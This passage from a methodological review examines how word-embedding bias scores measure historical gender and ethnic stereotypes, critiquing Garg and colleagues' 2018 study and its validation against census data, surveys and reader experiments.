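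A bias score is also a comparison between words within one decade, so rotation cannot change it. Take a neutral word w and a group vector v, and turn the whole embedding by Q. The new distance between them is

‖Qw − Qv‖² = (w − v)ᵀ QᵀQ (w − v) = (w − v)ᵀ(w − v) = ‖w − v‖²

because QᵀQ = I. The group vector is an average, and the average of the turned vectors is the turned average, so v ends up where it should. Both distances in the score stay the same, and so does their difference. In the example, the women's group vector moves from (0.9, 0.3) to (−0.3, 0.9), *nurse* is still 0.06 away from it, and its score is still +0.84.

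Gillani and Levy write that Garg and colleagues aligned their vectors using the Procrustes method. The Garg article doesn't mention this step, and by this argument it makes no difference whether they took it.

The argument applies only to rotation. Two training runs can also differ in ways that change the distances between words, for instance because one decade has more text than another.

### Comparing whole decades

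Garg and colleagues compare decades in two main ways. They average the scores of a word list in each decade and plot the averages. They also look at the pattern of scores across many words, in three steps:

1. They score each of several hundred adjectives in all nine decades, which gives nine lists of numbers.
2. They compute the correlation between every pair of lists, which gives a table with nine rows and nine columns. A high value means that the adjectives that leaned towards women in one decade also did so in the other.
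3. They test whether the table changes more sharply between some neighbouring decades than between others.

The shifting offsets that can distort the averages do not affect the correlation table, because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. For the same reason, the table cannot show a uniform change. If every adjective moved towards women by the same amount, the correlation between the decades would be 1.

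Hamilton and colleagues started each decade's SGNS training from the previous decade's vectors, which may also make neighbouring decades look alike. This can't be the whole explanation, because neighbouring decades are also the most alike in the table for the SVD vectors, which have no such link.

In the last step, Garg and colleagues subtract neighbouring columns of the table. In the occupations table, for example, the 1930s correlate at 0.90 with the 1960s and at 0.78 with the 1970s, so the difference in the 1930s row for the transition from the 1960s to the 1970s is 0.12. They leave out the rows for the two decades in each transition, where one of the values is a decade's correlation with itself. That leaves seven differences for each of the eight transitions, or 56 in all.

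They then compare the seven differences of one transition with the other 49 using the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value, the test computes the share of each set that lies below it. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. It is 0 if the two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. For gender and adjectives, the transition from the 1960s to the 1970s had the largest statistic, 0.857.

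The p-values are less reliable than the statistic. The test assumes independent observations, but the 56 differences come from only 36 distinct correlations, and all seven differences for a transition involve the same two decades. If the embedding for one decade were noisier than the rest, its correlations with every other decade would be lower, and the test might show a break on either side of it.

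The test can also give a significant result for a transition with unusually little change. In the occupation table, the columns for the 1980s and 1990s differ by no more than 0.02 in any of the seven rows. This is the smallest change in the table, yet it has the lowest p-value, 0.0002. The published statistics for occupations can be reproduced only if the test ignores the signs of the differences, and seven tiny differences then stand out from 49 mostly larger ones. A significant result means only that a transition is unlike the others, so the table is needed to tell whether it was a break.

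### When a period has little text

The easiest remedy for sparse text is to train on a longer period. Garg and colleagues had 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1988 to 2005 and wanted a score for each year, so they trained GloVe vectors on overlapping three-year windows. The score for 2000, for example, draws on articles from 1999 to 2001. This triples the text behind each score, but neighbouring scores share two thirds of their articles. It also blurs the timing of events, since the score for 2000 includes coverage of the September 11, 2001 attacks.

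Gillani and Levy tried pooling the whole corpus in a single model. Each word gets one vector that all the decades share, plus a small offset for each decade:

vector of w in decade a = γ(w) + β(w, a)

The model learns each word's shared vector and its decade offsets together, with a penalty on large offsets. It can therefore use text from the rest of the century to estimate the general meaning of a word that is rare in the 1910s. When the model was trained on COHA and scored with Garg's word lists, the gender scores roughly followed women's share of the workforce except in the early decades. The scores for Asian surnames matched neither the workforce figures nor Garg's results.

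The reason seems to be that the shared part dominates, since it was often ten to a hundred times as long as the offsets. In the model's version of 1910, *internet* is one of the words closest to *computer*, and in its version of 1930, *holocaust* is close to *war*. The separately trained vectors have no entry for *computer* before the 1960s, which is far more sensible. Pooling fills gaps in the early text with associations from later text, which makes it unsuitable for studying change.

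In the original version of this paper, the model's scores closely matched both Garg's scores and the workforce figures. Gillani and Levy later found that their program had reduced each group vector to a single number, joined vectors end to end instead of adding them, and looked up the wrong words. They published a correction stating that the results were invalid. They suspect that the faulty scores partly tracked how often the words occurred, and note that with only nine decades, two series can easily agree by chance. They had also rescaled both series before plotting them, which hid that most of the faulty scores had the wrong sign. A matching trend over nine points is therefore weak evidence that a calculation is correct.

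Gillani and Levy also applied the corrected model to 119 million words of American talk radio from a single month in 2018, with one offset per day. Separate daily models mostly indicated that hosts and callers did not describe refugees as outsiders, while the pooled model indicated that they did on every day. Gillani and Levy found the pooled result more plausible because talk radio leans conservative, but they had no independent measure to check it against.

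Dynamic embeddings are a compromise between separate and pooled models. Each period has its own vectors, but training penalises a word for moving far from its position in the period before. The vectors for all periods share one set of coordinates, so they need no alignment. Yao and colleagues trained a model of this kind on about 100,000 *New York Times* articles from 1990 to 2016, with the same 20,936 words in every year. Garg and colleagues suggested such models as a next step for their own work. Because the penalty favours gradual change, a sudden break in the text will be spread over several periods, which makes these models poorly suited to historians who want to find out whether a break occurred.

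À la carte embedding needs the least text. It builds a vector for a word from as little as one passage, by averaging the pretrained vectors of the surrounding words and multiplying the average by a fixed matrix. The matrix is chosen to turn such averages into the known vectors of frequent words as closely as possible. Without it, common words such as *the* would pull every average in the same direction. Researchers can therefore compare how two small sets of documents use a word without training a new embedding for either. But the surrounding words keep the same vectors in every period, so if those vectors come from modern text, a word vector built from a 1910 passage partly reflects modern usage.

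### Language models trained only on old text

Most newer language models learn from recent web pages, so they pose the same problem. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that further training on a few hundred old passages produces a fairly good imitation of period style but is unlikely to remove the risk of anachronism. In principle, the way to avoid that risk is to train a model from scratch on period text alone.

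In 2026, several groups trained language models only on text from before a cutoff date. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, used 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text from before 1913. To keep out modern wording, they also restricted the model's later training in answering questions to vocabulary from the historical documents. They assembled a test of 2,344 historical events to check the cutoff, and they report reasonable performance on tests of language understanding. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) does something similar for Classical Chinese, with a cutoff of 1840.

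These models can reproduce old stereotypes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models on Polish text from before 1918 and prompted them with a period phrase, "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model continued with a stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic report and invented figures that contradicted each other within three lines. After a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These outputs are evidence that the prejudice is in the model and that a prompt can bring it out. They don't show how strong the prejudice was or whether it grew or faded, which a decade-by-decade score is meant to measure.

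Such models are fluent, so people may also mistakenly treat one as a person drawn from a historical population. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), which studied people's conversations with a model of this kind, cautions against this. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models of the past, notes that there has been no easy way to check whether a model's answers are accurate or a caricature. The 2026 release of Talkie, a model with a cutoff of 1930, includes a useful control, a twin with the same design and training budget that was trained on modern web text. Differences between the two should mostly reflect their training text.

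### Scoring old documents with modern tools

Another approach scores whole documents instead of words. A sentence encoder is a language model that turns a passage into a single vector. Researchers encode both the items of a psychological questionnaire and the historical documents, then use the similarity between them as a measure of how strongly each document expresses the trait the questionnaire covers. Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari (2026) used this method in *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* to measure individualism, collectivism and honor in 54,670 Istanbul court records from 1513 to 1911.

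Researchers first adapted the encoders to Ottoman legal language by training them to match each record with its one-sentence summary. The best model then ranked the right record first 84% of the time and matched translated questionnaire items to the right trait with 90% accuracy. Scores for whole documents were less reliable and varied with the trait and the method. Honor was especially hard to test because the historians who labelled a sample found it in only 31 of 435 records. The questionnaires come from modern psychology, and the highest scores also reflected legal and institutional patterns specific to the period, so a high score for honor may not mean what it would in a modern survey.

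Many studies use modern tools with less adaptation. Baes, Haslam and Vylomova (2024), in *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications*, measured how the use of *mental illness* changed in psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2016. They used an off-the-shelf sentence encoder and ratings of how pleasant words are, collected from Americans in the 2010s. Modern ratings are fairly safe for recent decades but riskier for the 1910s.

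While compiling a list of ordinary words that have become slurs, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, found that language models tend to treat a word that is offensive today as if it had always been offensive. They therefore did not let a model judge a word's history directly. In the first round of filtering, they showed the model only the word's dictionary definitions, without the word or any dates.

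With decade embeddings, researchers can judge how positive or negative a word was from the language of the same period as the text, instead of relying on modern ratings. *Identifying and predicting stereotype change in large-scale language* did this for thousands of traits. Within each decade's vectors, it compared every trait with four positive words (*good*, *pleasant*, *excellent* and *wonderful*) and four negative ones, including *bad* and *unpleasant*. The study used these eight words because their meanings had barely shifted over the decades studied, according to drift scores that Hamilton and colleagues had computed from their aligned vectors.

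## Do the scores agree with censuses, surveys and readers?

A bias score is computed from text alone, so researchers need outside evidence to find out what it measures. Garg and colleagues compared their scores with census records of who did which job, with surveys of stereotypes, and with crowd workers' ratings of occupations. Most of these comparisons cover many words at one point in time. Far fewer test whether a score changes when society does, which is the claim that matters most to historians.

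### Occupations and the census

For each occupation, Garg and colleagues took the percentage of workers who were women and subtracted the percentage who were men. The result runs from −100 (all men) to +100 (all women). They plotted the 2015 figures for 66 occupations against the occupations' scores in the Google News vectors and fitted a straight line, which gave an r² of 0.499.

The r² of a line is the share of the variation in the scores that the line accounts for. It is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 gives an r² of 0.25. The table converts some of the values that appear below. Its last column gives the chance that, of two words picked at random, the one with the higher census figure or survey rating also has the higher score, assuming that both quantities follow bell curves. If the two were unrelated, the chance would be 50%.

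| r² | Correlation | Typical error, compared with guessing the average | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 95% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 87% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 71% | 75% |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 59% | 80% |

An r² of 0.5 is high enough to describe the pattern across many occupations, but too low to estimate the make-up of any one of them. In the Google News comparison, an occupation's score is typically about 0.035 away from the fitted line, which is as much as the line rises when women's share of an occupation grows by 24 percentage points. With an r² of 0.1, a score is nearly useless for a single word, though a list of a few hundred words can still show a real tendency.

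*Secretary* scores much closer to men than the share of women in the job would predict, presumably because newspapers often write about secretaries of state and defence. The score may accurately reflect how newspapers use the word, but it is a poor guide to the gender makeup of office secretaries.

Reviewers sometimes confuse the correlation with its square. Durrheim and colleagues report the Google News correlation as 0.50, when it is 0.71.

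The agreement is much weaker in other vectors. Garg and colleagues repeated the comparison with two sets of GloVe vectors and put the results in their appendix:

| Vectors | Occupations | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Google News (word2vec) | 66 | 0.499 |
| Google News, professional occupations only | 29 | 0.595 |
| Common Crawl web text (GloVe) | 66 | 0.149 |
| Wikipedia and newswire (GloVe) | 66 | 0.105 |

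The main text mentions the two GloVe tests only as further validation and doesn't give these figures. The GloVe embeddings differ from the Google News ones in both training text and training method, so the comparison can't show which of the two accounts for any difference in results.

The web result is especially puzzling because Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also used GloVe vectors trained on web text, and they found a correlation of 0.90 with labour statistics (r² = 0.81). They used a different list of occupations, different gender words and a different formula. Whatever the cause, the same kind of vectors can agree with the census closely or hardly at all, depending on the researcher's choices.

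For ethnic groups, Garg and colleagues compared Google News scores for 64 occupations with the 2010 census. The r² was 0.279 for Hispanic workers relative to White ones and 0.065 for Asian workers relative to White ones. The Asian result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041).

### Does a score mean the same thing in every decade?

To use the scores to study historical change, Garg and colleagues needed their relationship with census figures to stay stable over time. They fitted a separate line for each decade's vectors, using about 70 occupations each. Then they fitted one line to all 638 pairs of scores and census figures from the nine decades, which had an r² of 0.236. Letting that line shift up or down in each decade raised the r² only to 0.298.

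They concluded from this that a given score corresponds to roughly the same share of women in an occupation, whichever decade the vectors come from. If that were true, a researcher could read a score of −0.035 the same way in 1950 and in 1990.

The small rise in r² is weak support for this. Most of the variation in the scores is between occupations, such as *nurse* and *engineer*, and a term for the decade can't account for any of it. Change from decade to decade is a small part of the total variation, but it is the part that matters to a historian.

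The table shows the score that each decade's separate line predicts for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men. It also shows the results of Garg and colleagues' "leave-one-out" test, in which they predicted each decade's scores with a line fitted to the other eight. The errors are mean squared errors, in ten-thousandths.

| Decade | r² | Predicted score at equal numbers | Error with the decade's own line | Error with the line from other decades |
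|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910s | 0.233 | −0.042 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| 1920s | 0.224 | −0.045 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
| 1930s | 0.287 | −0.031 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| 1940s | 0.205 | −0.036 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 1950s | 0.210 | −0.049 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| 1960s | 0.282 | −0.043 | 5.7 | 6.1 |
| 1970s | 0.183 | −0.034 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| 1980s | 0.257 | −0.034 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| 1990s | 0.123 | −0.028 | 4.4 | 6.1 |

For six of the nine decades, using the line from other decades raises the error by about 7% or less, which supports the claim. In the 1990s it raises the error by 38%, from 0.00044 to 0.00061. Guessing the 1990s average score for every occupation, without using the census, would give a smaller error of about 0.00050, though this requires knowing that average. With the SVD vectors, the line from other decades is also less accurate than the average in the 1990s, but only slightly (0.00073 against 0.00072).

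The line's slope is positive in every decade, so occupations with more women do tend to score closer to women. But the line's height changes, so the same score can correspond to a job done mostly by women in one decade and mostly by men in another. A score of −0.035 corresponds to an occupation that is about 78% women on the 1950s line and about 29% women on the 1990s line.

In the model with a term for each decade, the terms rise by 0.023 between the 1950s and the 1990s. At that model's slope, for changes in the workforce to produce this gap, the average occupation's share of women would have had to rise by 48 percentage points more than it did.

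This extra rise could be real if writers' assumptions about women and work loosened faster than the workforce changed. It could also come from a change in how tightly the men's and women's words cluster. The census can't show which explanation is right. Historians would have no use for scores that only repeated the census, but where the scores differ from it, historians need other evidence that the difference is meaningful.

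### Occupations and popular stereotypes

Garg and colleagues had crowd workers' ratings of how strongly people associate each occupation with women or men, taken from the 2016 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues. For 44 occupations, they had the rating, the census figure and the Google News score.

The ratings predicted the scores better than the census did, with an r² of 0.655 against 0.452. A regression using both had an r² of 0.669, barely higher than with the ratings alone. In that regression, the ratings remained a strong predictor (p < 0.00001), but the census figure was no longer significant (p = 0.20).

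The census figure accounts for 54% of the variation in the ratings, but where public opinion and the workforce differ, the score tends to be closer to public opinion. This is the best evidence that the scores capture stereotypes as well as employment.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with a second calculation that seems to contain a mistake. They removed what the census could predict from both the scores and the ratings, and report that the remainders correlate at 0.811. Their regression tables imply 0.63. The published figure is almost identical to the plain correlation between scores and ratings, 0.81, so they may have reported that one by accident. A correlation of 0.63 still supports their argument, but less strongly.

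The result also depends on which occupations are on the list. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a much longer list in their own comparison and found a correlation of only 0.51. This check also applies only to recent text, because crowd workers can rate only present-day stereotypes.

### Adjectives and personality

Many of Garg and colleagues' historical claims concern adjectives, where the evidence is thinner. It comes from two studies by the psychologists John Williams and Deborah Best, from 1977 and 1990, in which people judged how strongly they associated each of 300 adjectives, such as *headstrong*, *fickle* and *talkative*, with women or men. Garg and colleagues compared these ratings with scores from the 1970s and the 1990s for the 230 adjectives frequent enough to have vectors.

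| Vectors | 1970s | 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | 0.062 | 0.095 |
| SVD | 0.127 | 0.116 |

These r² values come from the appendix's tables of regressions that also account for word frequency. The article itself gives a minimum of 0.095, and the captions to the appendix's charts give 0.095 for the 1970s and 0.086 for the 1990s, so at least one set of figures contains an error.

All four results are statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with 230 words. The scores put two adjectives in the same order as the raters did about 60% of the time. Garg and colleagues write, fairly, that the scores capture these stereotypes "although noisily". A list of the ten most "female" adjectives in a decade will therefore include several that people at the time would not have chosen.

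For ethnic stereotypes, the study used the Princeton trilogy, three surveys published in 1933, 1951 and 1969. Researchers gave Princeton undergraduates a list of traits and asked which ones applied to each of ten nationalities and ethnic groups. A trait's score for a group is the percentage of students who chose it. Garg and colleagues used the results for Chinese people, whom they represented with 17 surnames such as *chen* and *wong*, and matched each survey with vectors from the corresponding decade.

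Pooling the three surveys gave 35 pairs of survey results and bias scores, and a regression on them had an r² of 0.146 (p = 0.023). The pairs cover only 15 traits, such as *industrious* and *superstitious*, and most traits appear two or three times. The regression treats the pairs as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The surveys also sampled Princeton students, while the bias scores came from a national collection of books, magazines and newspapers, so some disagreement is inevitable.

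### Evidence about change

Agreement across words does not guarantee agreement over time, or the reverse. Scores could rank occupations perfectly within every decade and still drift up or down for reasons unrelated to women's employment. They could also track the average over time but rank the occupations badly.

For occupations, the evidence about change is a chart of the average score and the average census figure for the same occupations in each decade. The two lines follow each other fairly closely, and both rise from the 1950s to the 1990s. Charts for Asian and Hispanic workers look similar. The article gives no coefficient for these charts, and a match over nine points is weak evidence, as Gillani and Levy's faulty program showed.

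A better test would be whether the occupations that gained the most women also had the scores that moved furthest towards women. Distortions that shift all the scores together wouldn't affect this comparison. The data for this test exist, but Garg and colleagues don't report it. They also don't report whether scores changed for the adjectives whose ratings changed between 1977 and 1990.

Garg and colleagues compared changes in the scores with changes in survey answers once, for stereotypes of Chinese people. Twelve traits had survey results from both 1933 and 1969. The change in the percentage of students who chose a trait predicted the change in its bias score, with an r² of 0.472 (p = 0.014).

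This is the most direct evidence in the article that the scores follow changing attitudes, but it is based on only 12 words. A standard approximation puts the true correlation between 0.19 and 0.90, or an r² between 0.03 and 0.82. The regression errors are also strongly skewed, a sign that one or two traits lie far from the line, so removing a single trait might change the result considerably.

Better survey data might not settle the question, because the surveys disagree about what changed. Bhatia and Bhatia, in *Changes in Gender Stereotypes Over Time*, review several of them:

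- On a personality questionnaire in which people describe themselves, women's scores for femininity fell over about three decades, while their scores for masculinity stayed the same.
- In opinion polls of 30,000 American adults between 1946 and 2018, people increasingly saw women as caring and as competent, but not as more assertive or ambitious.
- A comparison of data from 1983 and 2014 found that gender stereotypes had hardly changed.

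Part of the conflict comes from comparing different things, such as how women see themselves and how others see them. The respondents have also changed, from students filling in paper forms to paid volunteers online. A bias score that rose or fell over these decades would match some of this research and contradict the rest.

Bhatia and Bhatia also point out that the Garg score shows only relative change, so it can't confirm or refute a survey finding that the image of women changed while the image of men did not.

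### Which beliefs embeddings get right

Garg and colleagues mostly tested gender and occupations, which may be where embeddings do best. Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, looked at a much wider range of beliefs. They surveyed 247 American crowd workers about 57 kinds of people, such as *judge*, *thug*, *teenager* and *sister*, on 17 dimensions. Each respondent rated four kinds of people on scales such as good or bad, powerful or powerless, young or old, and male or female. They also estimated what percentage of each kind belonged to each of five racial or ethnic groups, and said how strongly each word made them think of institutions such as medicine or the family.

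Joseph and Morgan then tried to reproduce the answers with 12 ready-made embeddings, several word lists and the formulas from five earlier papers, including Garg's. They added three existing survey datasets. Across all these combinations, the average correlation between scores and survey answers was 0.32, or an r² of about 0.1.

The choice of formula made little difference. The choice of embedding mattered more and could lower the correlation by as much as 0.35, but no embedding was best on every dimension, and nine of the 12 gave the highest correlation for at least one. Changing the word list had a large effect in one case, lowering the correlation for gender by about 0.5 when the words printed on the survey's own scale replaced *he* and *she*.

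Agreement depended most on the topic. The scores agreed well with beliefs about gender and institutions, and poorly with beliefs about race. The researchers cite a similar pattern in Garg's results, with correlations of 0.65 for gender and 0.15 for ethnicity, but these figures are again r² values. The correlations are 0.81 and 0.38, so there is still a gap, but a smaller one.

Much of the difference depends on how widely people's answers spread. If respondents give nearly every kind of person the same rating on a scale, the scores have little variation to match. The spread of the survey answers on a dimension correlated at 0.91 with how well embeddings measured it. Joseph and Morgan note that a list of people with strong racial associations and weak gender ones might have reversed the result. Occupations divide sharply by gender, which makes them a favourable test for Garg's method.

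Joseph and Morgan also checked individual beliefs. For each kind of person and each dimension, they found the others whom respondents had rated clearly higher or lower, and counted how often the embedding gave the same order. It did so in 75% of the comparisons from their own survey and 82% of those from the occupation ratings by Bolukbasi and colleagues, where guessing would give 50%. These figures overstate the method's accuracy, because they first picked the best embedding, word list and formula for each dimension using the survey answers, which a historian working on the 1920s would not have.

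Embeddings almost always matched survey responses on extreme beliefs, on which respondents also tended to agree, but were inconsistent on the rest. For example, on the scale of how likely respondents thought someone was to be Black, embeddings ranked *thug* and *criminal* perfectly but did poorly with *liberal*. Joseph and Morgan could not explain the difference. They suggest that researchers may be safest studying only the most extreme results, which is hard to do when studying gradual change.

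*Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (2026) trained separate embeddings on tweets from American states and from 99 countries, then compared their gender associations with 23 statistics on gaps between women and men in opportunity and status. Some of the associations matched the statistics. With so many statistics and several word lists, a few matches would occur by chance, and word frequency could explain others, as it did in van Loon and colleagues' regional study.

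### Do readers notice?

All these tests compare scores with something outside the text. In *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* (*Computational Communication Research*), Müller, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2025) argue that this isn't enough for researchers who want to describe the text itself. If a study claims that newspapers portray a minority more negatively than the facts justify, disagreement with the facts is the finding, so agreement with them can't be the test of the measure. They tested instead whether readers pick up the associations that a score measures.

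The researchers' corpus held 697,913 German news articles, which they had used in an earlier study of how the news links ethnic groups with fear or admiration. Nobody can read that many articles and report their overall associations, so the researchers built small packages of sentences and tested both a computer and people on them, in three steps.

They used the corpus's word vectors to find words close to fear and far from admiration, or the reverse. Then they collected pairs of sentences that linked Italians to an emotion through one of these words. One sentence might mention an Italian actor, and another, from elsewhere, an actor's admirable performance. Neither sentence calls Italians admirable. They collected 347 pairs for each emotion and 347 neutral pairs. There weren't enough fearful sentences about Italians, so they took some about Spaniards and changed the nationality.

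Second, they deleted every mention of Italians from the corpus, inserted one package at a time and trained new GloVe vectors, 100 times for each package. They scored the word *Italiener* with a measure identical in form to WEFAT. The typical scores followed the expected order from fear to admiration, though the neutral and admiration scores overlapped.

Third, 1,937 German-speaking volunteers each read 50 sentences from one of the packages and rated the portrayal of Italians on seven-point scales. The package they read accounted for 20% of the variation in ratings of positivity, 21% in admiration and 16% in fear. Ratings were most negative for the fear package and most positive for the admiration package. Contrary to one prediction, the admiration package did not make Italians seem any less frightening than the neutral one did.

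The effects are large for a few minutes of reading, and the experiment is the most careful check so far on whether these scores correspond to anything a reader would notice. It has some weaknesses as a test of *implicit* associations. Half the sentences in the fear package mention fear outright, though not in connection with Italians, so the page's general mood may have influenced the ratings. In a newspaper, the two halves of a pair would be scattered among thousands of articles. Some sentences about Italians are also obviously unflattering, such as the one in which an Italian politician blames the government for an escalation.

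Müller and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested one nationality, which they chose because its coverage was balanced, and 83.5% of the readers had the highest German school qualification. They compared only three packages, so the experiment can't show whether a score twice as large seems twice as strong to readers, which we would need to know to interpret a chart of scores over a century.

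They also consider a similar experiment on Garg's occupations. Researchers would have to assemble sentences that link men with nursing, for example, and readers who already think of nurses as women might not accept the association.

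## What did the 2018 study find for the United States?

The study's historical findings about occupations are better supported than those about character, because occupation scores agree moderately well with the census while adjective scores agree only weakly with surveys of the time. For both, the average of a long word list is more reliable than the score of any single word. The study's most striking claim, that stereotypes shifted abruptly at particular moments in American history, has the least support.

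### Occupations

In every decade from the 1910s to the 1990s, the words for occupations were on average closer to the words for men than to the words for women. The gap shrank from the 1950s onwards, while women's share of the same occupations rose. Garg and colleagues conclude that the bias in the text was declining.

Part of this change reversed an earlier one. The predicted score for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men fell from −0.031 in the 1930s to −0.049 in the 1950s, then rose to −0.034 by the 1980s. It first passed its 1930s level in the 1990s, at −0.028, so the rise is much smaller when measured from the 1930s than from the 1950s. In the SVD vectors, the low point comes a decade later (−0.073 in the 1960s) and the recovery is larger, reaching −0.044 in the 1990s.

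The occupations ranked closest to women and to men changed little. *Nurse* is the closest to women in all nine decades, and *architect* and *surveyor* are among the ten closest to men in all nine. Other entries are harder to explain. *Dentist* is among the ten closest to women in seven decades, although most American dentists were men throughout the century, and *sailor* is among them in three.

### Adjectives for women

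The next table lists, in order, the ten adjectives closest to each group in three of the nine decades. The scores for women are relative to men, and the scores for Asian surnames are relative to White surnames.

| Decade | Women | Asian surnames |
|---|---|---|
| 1910s | charming, placid, delicate, passionate, sweet, dreamy, indulgent, playful, mellow, sentimental | irresponsible, envious, barbaric, aggressive, transparent, monstrous, hateful, cruel, greedy, bizarre |
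| 1950s | delicate, sweet, charming, transparent, placid, childish, soft, colorless, tasteless, agreeable | disorganized, outrageous, pompous, unstable, effeminate, unprincipled, venomous, disobedient, predatory, boisterous |
| 1990s | maternal, morbid, artificial, physical, caring, emotional, protective, attractive, soft, tidy | inhibited, passive, dissolute, haughty, complacent, forceful, fixed, active, sensitive, hearty |

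The words in the women's lists shift from charm and placidity towards motherhood and care. The later words are also stereotypical, and Garg and colleagues call them "still potentially problematic".

Several words on these lists do not obviously describe women. *Morbid* ranks second in the 1990s, and *masculine* ranks third in the 1980s. An embedding places *masculine* near words for women if writers use it in passages about gender, no matter whom it describes. *Morbid*, *artificial* and *physical* may come from medical writing, in phrases such as "artificial insemination", but this is a guess. The men's lists have similar oddities. *Honorable* is among the top ten in every decade, perhaps partly because it is a title for judges and members of Congress. *Knowledge*, which is not an adjective, appears in four decades.

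Garg and colleagues discuss two single words. *Hysterical* was among the five adjectives closest to women in the 1920s and had dropped out of the top hundred by the 1990s, which they connect with its decline as a diagnosis for women. This account fits their own tables poorly. The word is missing from the top ten of the 1910s, when doctors still used the diagnosis, and it returns to the top ten in the Google News vectors, which come from more recent text than the 1990s embedding. *Emotional* rose instead, and was in the top ten in both the 1980s and the 1990s. In a footnote, Garg and colleagues warn that "dwelling on individual word rankings in isolation is potentially problematic", and they give *hysterical* and *emotional* as their example.

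### Competence and appearance

Lists of words on one theme are less erratic than single words. Garg and colleagues took 28 adjectives for competence, such as *intelligent*, *logical* and *thoughtful*, and fitted a straight line to their scores from the 1960s to the 1990s. On average, the words moved towards women by 0.005 per decade (p = 0.0036). They still leaned towards men in the 1990s, and at that rate they would have become neutral shortly after 2020. The line has an r² of 0.074, so time accounts for about 7% of the variation in the scores. Most of the rest comes from differences between words.

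A second list of 25 adjectives for physical appearance, such as *attractive*, *ugly* and *fashionable*, showed no significant trend (p = 0.27).

Words for both intelligence and appearance drifted towards women. The intelligence trend was statistically significant, while the appearance trend, about 0.002 per decade, was not. But the difference between the two trends is only about as large as its standard error, so nobody has shown that they differ. The results therefore don't quite support the conclusion that writers came to credit women with more intelligence while dwelling on their looks as much as ever.

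The competence trend may reflect a general drift towards women rather than a change specific to competence. Over the same four decades, the predicted score for an occupation with equal numbers of women and men rose from −0.043 to −0.028, or 0.005 per decade, the same rate as the competence trend. The drift could be real, or a change in how tightly the group words cluster could have produced it. The regression also overstates the strength of its evidence because it treats 28 words in four decades as 112 independent observations, so anything that shifted all the words in one decade would count 28 times.

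### Asian surnames

Garg and colleagues report that hostile descriptions of Asian Americans gave way to a milder stereotype. Before 1950, the words closest to Asian surnames included words for outsiders such as *barbaric*, *monstrous* and *cruel*. By the 1980s, words such as *passive*, *complacent* and *sensitive*, which match later stereotypes of Asian Americans, had largely replaced them.

The full set of nine lists is messier than the three in the article. The 1920s list includes *mellow*, *relaxed* and *compassionate*. *Passive* appears only in the 1990s list, together with its opposite, *active*.

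The lists also change suspiciously fast. On average, nearly five of the ten words on a women's list reappear on the next decade's list. For Asian surnames, the average is between one and two, and the whole list changes between the 1930s and 1940s and again between the 1970s and 1980s. American stereotypes of Asian people surely did not change completely twice in one century. The surnames were rare in the earlier text, so their vectors are noisy, and rankings based on small differences between noisy scores will change from one decade to the next.

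The full list of outsider adjectives, which includes *devious*, *venomous* and *brutal*, gives more convincing evidence than the top-ten lists. On average, these words moved away from Asian surnames over the century, apart from an interruption around the Second World War. Garg and colleagues show this trend in a chart, without a regression or a significance test. But averaging about 20 words removes much of the noise, and occupation words moved closer to Asian surnames on average over the same period. A distortion that moved all words in the same direction could not have produced both trends.

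It is less clear how well the trend reflects stereotypes of Asian *Americans*, because surnames such as *wang*, *li* and *kim* also belong to people in China and Korea, whom American books and newspapers often mention because of wars and diplomacy. In the Google News vectors, the ten occupations closest to Asian surnames include *professor*, *scientist* and *physicist*, which Garg and colleagues interpret as the "model minority" stereotype of high-achieving immigrants. But *official* and *secretary* rank second and third, and these seem to come from news about foreign governments. The outsider words of the 1910s and 1940s may similarly describe foreigners, including wartime enemies, as much as Asian Americans.

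### Islam and terrorism in the *New York Times*

Garg and colleagues used the same method on *New York Times* articles to compare words for Islam with words for Christianity. As neutral words, they used about 45 terms, including *terror*, *bomb* and *violence*. These terms were closer to the words for Islam than to those for Christianity in every year from 1988 to 2005. The gap grew after the World Trade Center bombing in 1993 and again after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

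This is the study's only historical result with nearly yearly detail, and its timing makes sense, but the word lists make it hard to interpret. The Islam list includes *ayatollah*, *emir*, *sheik*, *sunni* and *shiite*, which are common in reports on Middle Eastern politics. The Christianity list is mostly religious vocabulary, such as *baptism*, *resurrection* and *salvation*, and has no *pope* or *bishop*. The terrorism list includes *military*, *war*, *soldier* and *militia*. An article on fighting between Sunni and Shiite militias in Iraq would therefore raise the score without mentioning terrorism, and the second rise includes 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq.

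The score also can't distinguish between a newspaper that portrays Muslims as violent and one that reports violence in Muslim countries. For occupations, Garg and colleagues can use census data as a partial check on what happened outside the text, but they have no such check here.

### Did stereotypes change abruptly?

The boldest claims concern dates. Garg and colleagues based them on the correlations between different decades' adjective scores. In a chart of these correlations, a sudden change should appear as two blocks of decades that resemble each other internally but not across the divide. They saw such divides in three places:

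- For women, between the 1960s and 1970s, at the height of the women's movement.
- For Asian surnames, in the 1960s, when the Immigration and Nationality Act of 1965 opened the country to many more Asian immigrants, and in the 1980s, when a second generation was growing up.
- For Russian surnames, in the 1950s, at the start of the Cold War, with a "minor shift" around the Russian Revolution.

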